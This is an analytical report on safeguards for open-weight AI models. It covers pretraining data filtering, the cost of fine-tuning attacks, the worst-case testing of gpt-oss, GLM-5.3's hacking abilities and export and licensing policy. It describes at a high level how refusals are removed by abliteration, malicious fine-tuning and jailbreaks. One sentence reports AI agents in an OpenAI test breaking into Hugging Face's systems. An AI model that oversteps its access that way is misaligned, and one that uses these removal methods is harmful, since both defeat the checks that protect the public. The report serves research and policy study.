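A model can score well on multiple-choice questions without knowledge of the subject. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder test in which the model had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test. They still scored somewhat higher on the multiple-choice version than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that trains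 a finished model to scramble its activations on dangerous subjects.

The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology in tests of general knowledge, everyday reasoning and reading. This is a considerable advantage over TAR, which substantially reduced general ability. They caution that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests miss.

The team also fine-tuned the filtered models on the 24,453 documents for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens, and reported that they were more than ten times as resistant as models whose safeguards were added after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models recovered no dangerous knowledge from the same text. A business that adapts a filtered model to its own work is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

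The difference probably comes from how much training an attacker has to do. The knowledge is still in a hardened model's weights, and a little training can make it accessible again. The attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, which takes more data and more steps.

An attack that optimised changes to the models' internal activations did better than expected, raising the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice test but not on the harder one. The researchers suspect that it taught the models to guess better. They also tried replacing the missing documents with false ones written by Claude, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This didn't clearly help, and in many cases it raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

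These were small models with no training as chatbots, and they were less capable than other open models of their size. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original biology questions. The results are good evidence that filtering can keep a subject out of a small model, but they don't show that it would work as well on a much larger one. Larger models learn more from each document, so a few documents that slip through may be enough to teach them the subject. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also ask whether a model could work out dangerous facts from harmless texts that a filter would let through.

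### Missing facts supplied in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if the prompt includes it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The questions were hard for non-experts to answer without the summary but easy with it. The filtered models answered well when given the summaries.

Circuit breaking helped here because it made it harder for the model to use dangerous text in the prompt, as well as its own knowledge. A model with both protections resisted more kinds of attack than one with either alone. But none of the defences worked when the researchers first fine-tuned the models and then supplied the summaries.

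The researchers point out that someone who can find the right text could read it without the model. This limits the danger when the answer is in a single passage. It is less reassuring if an attacker has dozens of papers but can't understand them, since language models are especially good at explaining and combining documents. A model connected to a search engine could also find the documents itself.

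The same weakness could be useful in a hosted model. The operator could filter the training data and give only trusted users access to a database of the removed material. A vaccine researcher could then get help with a dangerous virus while other users of the same model could not.

### Which harms filtering suits

Filtering seems to work best when a harm depends on precise technical knowledge that appears in a small share of the training data. Other researchers have instead removed toxic or generally harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such family of models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

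They suspect the difference is between knowledge and tendencies. A model needs particular facts to explain a laboratory technique, but it can write an insult with ordinary vocabulary. Some exposure to abuse may also help it recognise what to avoid. If they are right, filtering would do little to prevent hate speech or phishing emails, because a model that can write a convincing business letter can also write a convincing scam.

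Even within science, the results are mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields than for niche topics, and they cite a test in which it was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Comparisons are difficult because developers often don't publish how much text they removed. Cybersecurity is particularly hard because attacking and defending a network require closely related knowledge, so removing all of it would also deprive defenders of a useful tool.

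Sexual images are another difficult case, because a filter that removes them can also remove harmless pictures of people, as happened with Stable Diffusion 2.0.

### What it costs to break a safeguard

A claim that a safeguard "resists 10,000 steps" means that the attacks its developers tried did not restore the dangerous ability within 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. A longer attack might still restore it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands, so a cost in money is easier to interpret than a number of steps.

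The researchers' longest attacks ran for 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on safeguards against biological misuse, estimates the price at about $200, or 2 cents per step. At that rate, an attacker with $10,000 could afford 500,000 steps on a model of this size, fifty times as many as the researchers tried.

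Computing also becomes cheaper every year. To keep out an attacker with a budget of B for t years, a safeguard must cost at least

C = B · rᵗ

to break today, where r is the factor by which costs fall each year. The essay takes two values of r from estimates by the research group Epoch AI. One is 1.4, for cheaper hardware alone, and the other is 4.2, which adds improvements in training methods. For a budget of $10,000 and three years of protection, C is about $27,000 at the lower rate and $741,000 at the higher one. At 2 cents per step, the safeguard would have to withstand 1.4 million or 37 million steps. The higher rate may be too pessimistic because it describes the cost of training a new model to a given standard. Better training methods may not make it cheaper to alter an existing model by the same amount.

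Larger models cost more to fine-tune. If the cost per step rises in proportion to the number of weights, 10,000 steps on a model with 70 billion weights would cost about $2,000. But larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so an attacker might need fewer steps. The essay identifies no published measurements of how tamper resistance changes with size. The protection a safeguard can provide is also limited, because nobody would pay more to remove it than to train an equivalent model without it.

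The number of steps also doesn't show how quickly a safeguard weakens. One safeguard might lose most of its effect in the first hundred steps and another only near the end, yet both could look equally bad if the model is tested only before and after the attack. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, measures the model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into one score, the tamper resistance integral.

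Training data may cost an attacker more than computing. The WMDP datasets and test questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good data for a real attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Their simulated attacker already had the data, so the $200 covers only computing. However, a real attacker might not have to write the data. Kaunismaa and colleagues made an open-weight model considerably more dangerous by fine-tuning it on harmless answers from a model with safeguards. Anyone who collects the data can also share it or publish the altered model, so later users pay almost nothing.

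How much a cost deters people also depends on what else they have to buy. According to the essay, $10,000 would probably not deter someone who could already pay for the laboratory work that a biological weapon requires.

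## Two releases compared, gpt-oss in 2025 and GLM-5.3 in 2026

No known safeguards in a model's weights survive every attempt to remove them, so a developer considering publishing a model needs to know what it could do without them. OpenAI tried to find out before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. A year later the Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5.3, a model much better at attacking software, after a delay of about two weeks.

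### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models that OpenAI planned to publish, as dangerous as a skilled and well-equipped attacker could. They called this malicious fine-tuning. Part of the training removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with harmful requests. The rest was meant to improve its abilities in biology and cybersecurity, because a model that never refuses poses little threat if its answers are poor.

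The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The biology tasks related to creating biological threats, and the model could search the web during them. For cybersecurity, it wrote and ran code to solve capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, in both areas. In both areas, OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards. The altered model might have been slightly better at biology than other developers' open-weight models, but Wallace and colleagues concluded that it did not substantially advance what open models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish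 gpt-oss.

This was a more demanding test than checking whether the finished model refused harmful requests, since an attacker can remove the refusals. But it measured only what one team could do with 2025 methods, and only in two subjects. gpt-oss also had no help from a stronger model during the test. In the later hacking experiment by Brown and colleagues, such help made gpt-oss-120b much more capable.

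### How small steps add up

Another weakness of the argument from other open models is that it lets dangerous ability rise in small steps without anyone deciding that the level reached is safe. Suppose every developer agrees to publish a model only if it scores at most 5 points higher than the best existing open model on a test of dangerous ability. If the best model scores 40, the next can score 45, the one after that 50, and the sixth new model can score 70 with every developer having followed the rule.

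A fixed limit prevents this. If nobody may publish a model that scores above 60, the fifth release in the series fails, however good its rivals are. OpenAI's "High" level was such a limit, so the decision on gpt-oss did not depend only on the comparison with rivals. The limit comes under pressure when a developer's model reaches it and a competitor has already published an equally capable one. Holding the new model back would then protect few people, because attackers could use the competitor's. That argument is reasonable in each case, but accepting it every time lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone.

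### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In June 2026 Z.ai published GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the model rivalled leading American models at carrying out tasks and cost about half as much to run, and security researchers worried that it would make automated hacking cheaper.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

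In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, and publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved developing an exploit, a program that attacks software through a flaw in it. These tasks stated no harmful purpose, and the model never refused, so an attacker would not need to remove its refusals for this kind of work. CAISI tested the model with its refusals in place and described the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

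In July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, at first only as a hosted model. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found it better than GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks but well behind the best American models. One test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 completed 11 of the 32 steps, Kimi K3 completed 17, and the best American models completed 28.5.

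Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is much weaker evidence of how the model would perform against well-defended companies.

### The two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted time to test and strengthen its controls. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* adds that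 verified users could apply for the most sensitive functions through a "trusted access" programme.

Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber ability had "developed faster than we expected" and called it emergent. That word is misleading here because it usually describes abilities that appear without anyone training for them. Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks to make it better at finding vulnerabilities, though the size of the improvement may still have surprised the company.

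GLM-5.3 also has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to further training. GLM-5.2's weights were already public when CAISI assessed it in July, so a company with Z.ai's skill and data could train the model to be much better at writing exploits. Few attackers have those resources, but a pre-release test of what a model could do in the worst case can't anticipate every improvement in training methods.

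Z.ai also tried the model on real software. It reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects and classed 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026). If the company's own counts are right, giving security partners early access is useful because the projects' developers could fix the flaws before attackers had the same tool.

The delay could improve the safeguards much less, because neither refusal training nor limits on sensitive functions would restrict people who ran the model themselves. There is also no sign that Z.ai reduced the model's abilities, since the published score for finding vulnerabilities was 84.5% both at the announcement and on the model card released with the weights.

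Sources differ slightly on when the weights were released. The date is 25 August in noze's *GLM-5.3*, from an Italian technology company, and 28 August in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), from a German site.

### The licence

Hugging Face's record of *GLM-5.3* lists the model's licence as "other", though some reports gave it as MIT, a very permissive software licence. GLM-5.2 was released under MIT, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*. The confusion probably comes from GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with about 320 billion weights that Z.ai released under MIT. DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* mentions only the smaller model's licence.

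The larger model's licence is nearly the same as the MIT licence, as noze explains. It lets people use, change, fine-tune and sell the model, with one extra condition. The condition applies to companies that offer others access to the model as a service and that, with their affiliates, have had revenue of more than $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months. These companies must pass a security review by Z.ai, which decides what the review covers, before any commercial use.

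This gives Z.ai some control over the largest cloud companies and almost none over anyone else. Abliteration, the start-up that sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, would need a review only if it had revenue on that scale. A criminal group would presumably ignore the licence.

GLM-5.3's size is more of an obstacle than its licence. The model has about 753 billion weights, and KIberblick puts the minimum for running it at 217 gigabytes. If that is the size of a compressed copy, each weight gets about 2.3 bits, compared with 8 in Z.ai's standard version. Compression that heavy usually makes a model less accurate. Most people would have to rent hardware or use Flash. According to noze, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times by 2 September.

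### What the cyber scores measure

Z.ai published results on three cyber tests. CyberGym measures how well a model finds known vulnerabilities. ExploitBench gives the model 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code in web pages, and awards partial credit for each stage of an exploit. ExploitGym counts how many of 869 tasks the model completes. The table shows some of the results on the model card, including those for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

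| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 39 tasks | 130 tasks | 247 tasks | 293 tasks |

GLM-5.3 was as good as the leading American models at finding flaws but considerably worse at turning them into attacks. Its lead of less than one point on CyberGym comes from a single run of 1,507 tasks, so it could easily be due to chance. For ExploitGym, noze points out that Z.ai does not list the two American models among those it tested itself, so their scores may come from a different set-up.

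For the time limits on ExploitGym, Z.ai calculated how long each model would have taken at a standard speed, rather than measuring the actual time. The speed was 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. According to noze, this gives the models equal numbers of tokens, but that seems wrong, because in two hours at those speeds GLM-5.3 could produce about 828,000 tokens and Kimi K3 only 288,000.

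With a two-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks, nearly three times as many as Kimi K3's 36. Kimi K3 would need almost six hours to produce as many tokens as GLM-5.3 could in two. With a six-hour limit, Kimi K3 completed 70 tasks, so GLM-5.3 completed about one and a half times as many for roughly the same number of tokens. Either comparison might matter to an attacker, depending on whether time or computing power is scarcer.

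The top ExploitBench score among open models rose from 24% with GLM-5.2 in June to 32% with Kimi K3 in July and 54% with GLM-5.3 in August. A rule that compared each release with the best existing open model would have had a good chance of stopping GLM-5.3, because it scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3. But now that GLM-5.3 is public, the next developer could release a model that scores 55% and truthfully claim that it adds almost nothing to what is already available.

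### The American assessments

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, and Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) on 29 September. CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. According to *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* in Tom's Hardware, CAISI also found that the model could fully automate exploits at a level similar to Claude Mythos Preview.

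Mythos Preview is a hosted model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 as the first able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. In Anthropic's run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). A difference of six attempts is too small to show that either model is better. These percentages are much lower than Z.ai's 54.4% because they exclude partial credit.

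The two models were also close on an internal Anthropic test that required taking full control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the test had 100 tasks and that two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved none of them.

Benchmarks test a model on flaws that are already known, so Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for new ones. In one session it found several in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. In another test, the smaller Flash model combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Security researchers supervised this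 work, so it is better evidence of how much the models could help an expert than of what a beginner could do.

Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The comparison is partly between a hosted model with classifiers and a downloadable one without them. Tom's Hardware reported that GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models when no such techniques were used.

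Anthropic then removed the refusals by abliteration. The altered GLM-5.3 refused 6% of harmful requests and the altered Flash 14%, and GLM-5.3 kept most of its ordinary abilities. Anthropic put the computing cost at about $4,400, far more than Arditi and colleagues spent on a smaller model in 2024. A criminal group or a state could easily afford that, and only one person has to pay it because others can copy the altered model.

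Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in persuading customers and governments that its rival's cheaper model is dangerous. Tom's Hardware also noted that Anthropic was considering a stock market listing and had called for regulation. OpenAI, another competitor, had already reacted on 17 August, when its president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with cyber skills close to the best available.

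This is a good reason to check Anthropic's results, and outsiders can check some of them because ExploitBench and GLM-5.3's weights are public. The internal test and the results for Mythos Preview are much harder to reproduce. CAISI sells no competing product, though it belongs to a government that regards China as a rival. Z.ai's own figures are also consistent with Anthropic's results. The ExploitBench score that Z.ai published for GLM-5.3 is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview in July.

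The evidence that GLM-5.3 is a capable hacking tool is therefore fairly strong. Fasano and colleagues also conclude that its release has "significantly" increased what malicious actors can do, but that depends on how those actors use the model, which a benchmark cannot measure.

### Lambert's objection

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, replied to Anthropic on 6 October 2026 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The weights had been available for about six weeks by then. His objection is a useful check on predictions of immediate disaster.

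But it is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. When hackers run GLM-5.3 on their own computers, no company has the kind of records that exposed the 2025 espionage campaign. A victim may find the stolen data and the malicious software without learning which model, if any, wrote the software. Investigations also take time. Anthropic took about two months to publish its report on the 2025 campaign, even though it had the attackers' requests.

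The lack of known attacks is more informative about the scale of misuse. If thousands of unskilled people were using the model to break into companies, investigators would probably have found altered copies on some seized computers or noticed a sharp increase in attacks on recently discovered flaws. A few skilled groups using it quietly would leave much less evidence. Six weeks is too short to settle the question, which will stay hard to answer unless investigators can find out which models attackers used.

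### How much time restricted access buys

Anthropic argued that restricting Mythos Preview would give defenders a head start. The length of that head start depends on how far open models are behind hosted ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

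AISI measured the gap between open and hosted models by finding the earlier hosted model that performed about as well as an open one and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On the simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

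AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and its weights came out between four and five months later, near the short end of AISI's range. In an earlier Interconnects post, *GLM-5.3* (2026), Lambert writes that the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at its work and has been developing this line of models for longer than almost anyone. If he is right, there is little reason to expect the gap to widen again soon.

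A lead of a few months is useful, but repairing software is slow. Suppose a defender with access to a restricted model finds a software flaw two months after the model's release. The software's makers take another month to write and test a fix, and a hospital that uses the software installs updates every three months. The hospital might not have the fix until six months after the release. That is soon enough if open models take seven months to catch up, but too late if they take four.

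Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. ExploitBench tests this situation by giving the model both the flawed software and the fix. As models get better at working backwards from a fix, people who are slow to install updates are at greater risk. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing had helped defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, but each discovery protects people only after they install the fix.

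Z.ai's two weeks lengthened the head start by about an eighth if the gap is four months, and by less if it is seven. The head start applies only to attackers who cannot get access to the hosted model. Someone who deceives the model's operator, as the hackers did in 2025, can begin at once.

AISI estimated that one attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. An attacker with a fixed budget can therefore make nearly twice as many attempts with the open model, without risking a ban.

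Lawfare published an argument that keeping dangerous models from criminals is an unwinnable battle, and that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems. AISI's figures support the second claim more than the first. Even if restrictions only delay attackers, the delay gives defenders time to secure their systems. But a restricted model helps only the defenders its developer selects. A small software project or a hospital outside Project Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview to check its own systems, but it can use GLM-5.3.

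## What governments, hosts and developers can do

Before restricting a model, a government needs to know its marginal risk, which is the risk its release adds beyond that of existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out six steps for estimating it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst picks one threat, such as phishing, and works out how common it would be without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then looks for evidence of how much risk open models add, considers how easily people could defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions behind the result.

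Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies had skipped some of these steps, and that the research could not yet show how large the marginal risk was. In two worked examples, they judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically and considerable for sexual images made without consent. In a July 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government monitor the models and prepare to act.

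The judgement about software flaws is out of date, because no open model in 2024 could attack software nearly as well as GLM-5.3. There is also more evidence of real misuse. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). This is evidence that attackers use such models, but it doesn't measure marginal risk. Measuring that would require estimating how many of the attacks the same hackers could have carried out with an American hosted model, an older open model or ordinary hacking tools.

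### Arguments for and against open weights

In July 2026 about two dozen companies and groups, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed a letter that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted on X. The letter urged lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", according to *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

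The economic argument is that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, so hosts compete and prices fall towards the cost of the computing. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* attributes the success of Chinese models mainly to this. According to Vercel figures cited by Global Times, open-weight models handled 54% of the tokens on Vercel's service on 25 August 2026. Vercel passes developers' requests on to many different models. The figure covers one platform on one day, so it doesn't measure open-weight models' share of the whole market.

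Outside researchers also need access to weights. Without it, they could not have found the direction that controls refusal or tested how well safeguards survive fine-tuning. Open weights also help defenders. When AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company used open models to investigate. An investigator who runs a model privately can give it stolen passwords and malicious code without sending them to another company. A hosted model's filters might also block such material.

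The case for limiting the release of weights is that developers cannot monitor or recall weights once they are public, and the model's refusals last only until somebody edits the weights to remove them. This matters little unless the model could do serious harm without its refusals, for example by writing working exploits. If developers withheld only a few such models, most of the benefits of openness would remain, but researchers would lose access to the models they most need to study, and the companies that sell the best closed models would face less competition.

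Both sides have money at stake. Shivam points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models. Anthropic sells access to closed models.

### European rules

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data.

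The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not the weights are public. Epoch AI estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The most capable Chinese open models may therefore be subject to these duties in Europe.

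A model also qualifies only if its licence is free enough. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict use once a user passes a certain size. GLM-5.3's licence requires the largest hosting companies to pass a security review by Z.ai, so the model might not qualify even if it posed no systemic risk.

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties for the change, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit would be about 6.7 × 10²⁴. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Even the longest attacks on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training.

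Someone who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result therefore doesn't normally take on a model provider's duties, though other rules may apply, such as the ban on systems that generate abuse imagery. The Act puts most of the burden on the original developer, who can no longer control the published model. The Act can still help before release if the developer tests the model with its refusals removed and withholds it if it is dangerous. After release, the Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market, but people will keep the copies they have.

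### Testing and legislation in the United States

American developers submit models for federal testing voluntarily. CAISI, the government body that assessed GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on this basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In early June 2026 the White House issued an executive order asking for early access to models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

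Giving testers early access matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. If testers find a dangerous ability in a hosted model after launch, the operator can add a filter or withdraw the model. CAISI can download any open-weight model and test it without the developer's help, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then attackers can download it too.

Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would give CAISI a basis in law and $100 million a year for three years. Developers that have trained the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents and hire independent auditors every six months. Before each release, they would also have to disclose which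 risks they had assessed and what they had found. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Many of the harms in the cases so far are much smaller, including scams, sexual images and most break-ins. The revenue limit would also exempt a small company with a very capable open model. In return for the new duties on large developers, states would lose for three years the power to regulate how companies build models, though they could still regulate how people use them.

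Another bill, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, would promote American open models. Congress advanced it on 1 September 2026 but did not pass it. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), the bill aims to increase the use of American models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. Global Times, which accuses the bill of double standards, reports that the bill would require regular public announcements about those risks.

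The warnings could help a business choose a model. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which Chinese models were easier to jailbreak and several wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. But a warning that a model's refusals are weak won't deter a criminal who wants a model without refusals.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, makes a related argument that safer American open-weight models should be a national priority. Such models would reduce dependence on foreign developers. They would reduce misuse only if they remained safe after editing, for example because their developers had kept dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The Chinese models would also still be in circulation.

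### Export controls and free speech

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to hosted models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Shivam.

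The government could give this order because the models ran on Anthropic's servers. American export rules generally don't cover published technology. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the largest closed models but exempted published weights, and the government rescinded it that May. Khawam argues that controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once the weights are public.

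Computing power may be one such chokepoint. Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department has required licences to limit Chinese companies' use of large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres outside China. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, people familiar with the companies said Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, could be delayed into 2027. They said Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to become twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

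These predictions come from anonymous sources, and the companies are looking for alternatives. Moonshot is trying to rent computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The rule also can't stop companies from training existing models further. On 23 November, four days after the rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model. The rule slows harmless projects as much as dangerous ones, because it limits computing power whatever the model is for.

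A U.S. law requiring permission to publish weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. The closest precedents concern encryption. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that a mathematician's source code was speech and that export licensing unlawfully restrained him from publishing it, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

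A court might treat weights more like a machine than a text, because nobody can read billions of them the way programmers read source code to learn how a program works. On the other hand, researchers publish weights to share their results, and other researchers study them. If the usual protections for speech applied, a licensing body would have to decide quickly, and an applicant could go promptly to court. This would protect developers from indefinite delay but limit how long the government could spend testing a model.

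### China's draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to a catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The proposal would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would require a licence to export AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, if they meet certain benchmarks, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions On The Export Of Advanced* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Akin.

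An exporter would also need a licence for the weights, source code and other core technology of a large model that met any one of three conditions:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk reported that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached this level by 20 October.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights. Epoch AI counts four Chinese models above this limit, including Kimi K3.
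- It ranks in the global top ten on public evaluations of overall performance, specialised abilities, use, safety or training efficiency.

The ranking condition could cover many models, because the draft doesn't name a ranking body and rankings often differ. A size limit is clearer but easier to avoid. GLM-5.4 has about 750 billion weights, well under the limit, and Z.ai claims that it performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion.

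The effect on a covered model would depend on how people abroad accessed it. The table combines Akin's account with The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

| How a model in the licensed group reaches users abroad | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or other online service | No licence |
| As a lightweight version on a user's device | No licence |
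| On servers abroad that the Chinese developer owns | Licence, possibly automatic |
| On other servers abroad | Licence |
| Through publication of new weights | Licence, possibly automatic |
| As weights that are already public | No licence |

The ministry has said it would clear open-source exports as soon as companies filed for them. If it does, the draft would give officials more information about new open models without stopping many of them. Alex Colville, an analyst of Chinese AI whom Shivam cites, thought it was unclear what this promise would mean in practice. He also expected the new requirements to delay or prevent some partnerships with foreign cloud companies. The automatic licences would not apply to prohibited technologies, and a developer might not know in advance whether officials would treat a general model with strong hacking skills as prohibited.

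ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public weights also gives companies a reason to hurry, because a developer that publishes before the rules take effect avoids the new requirements.

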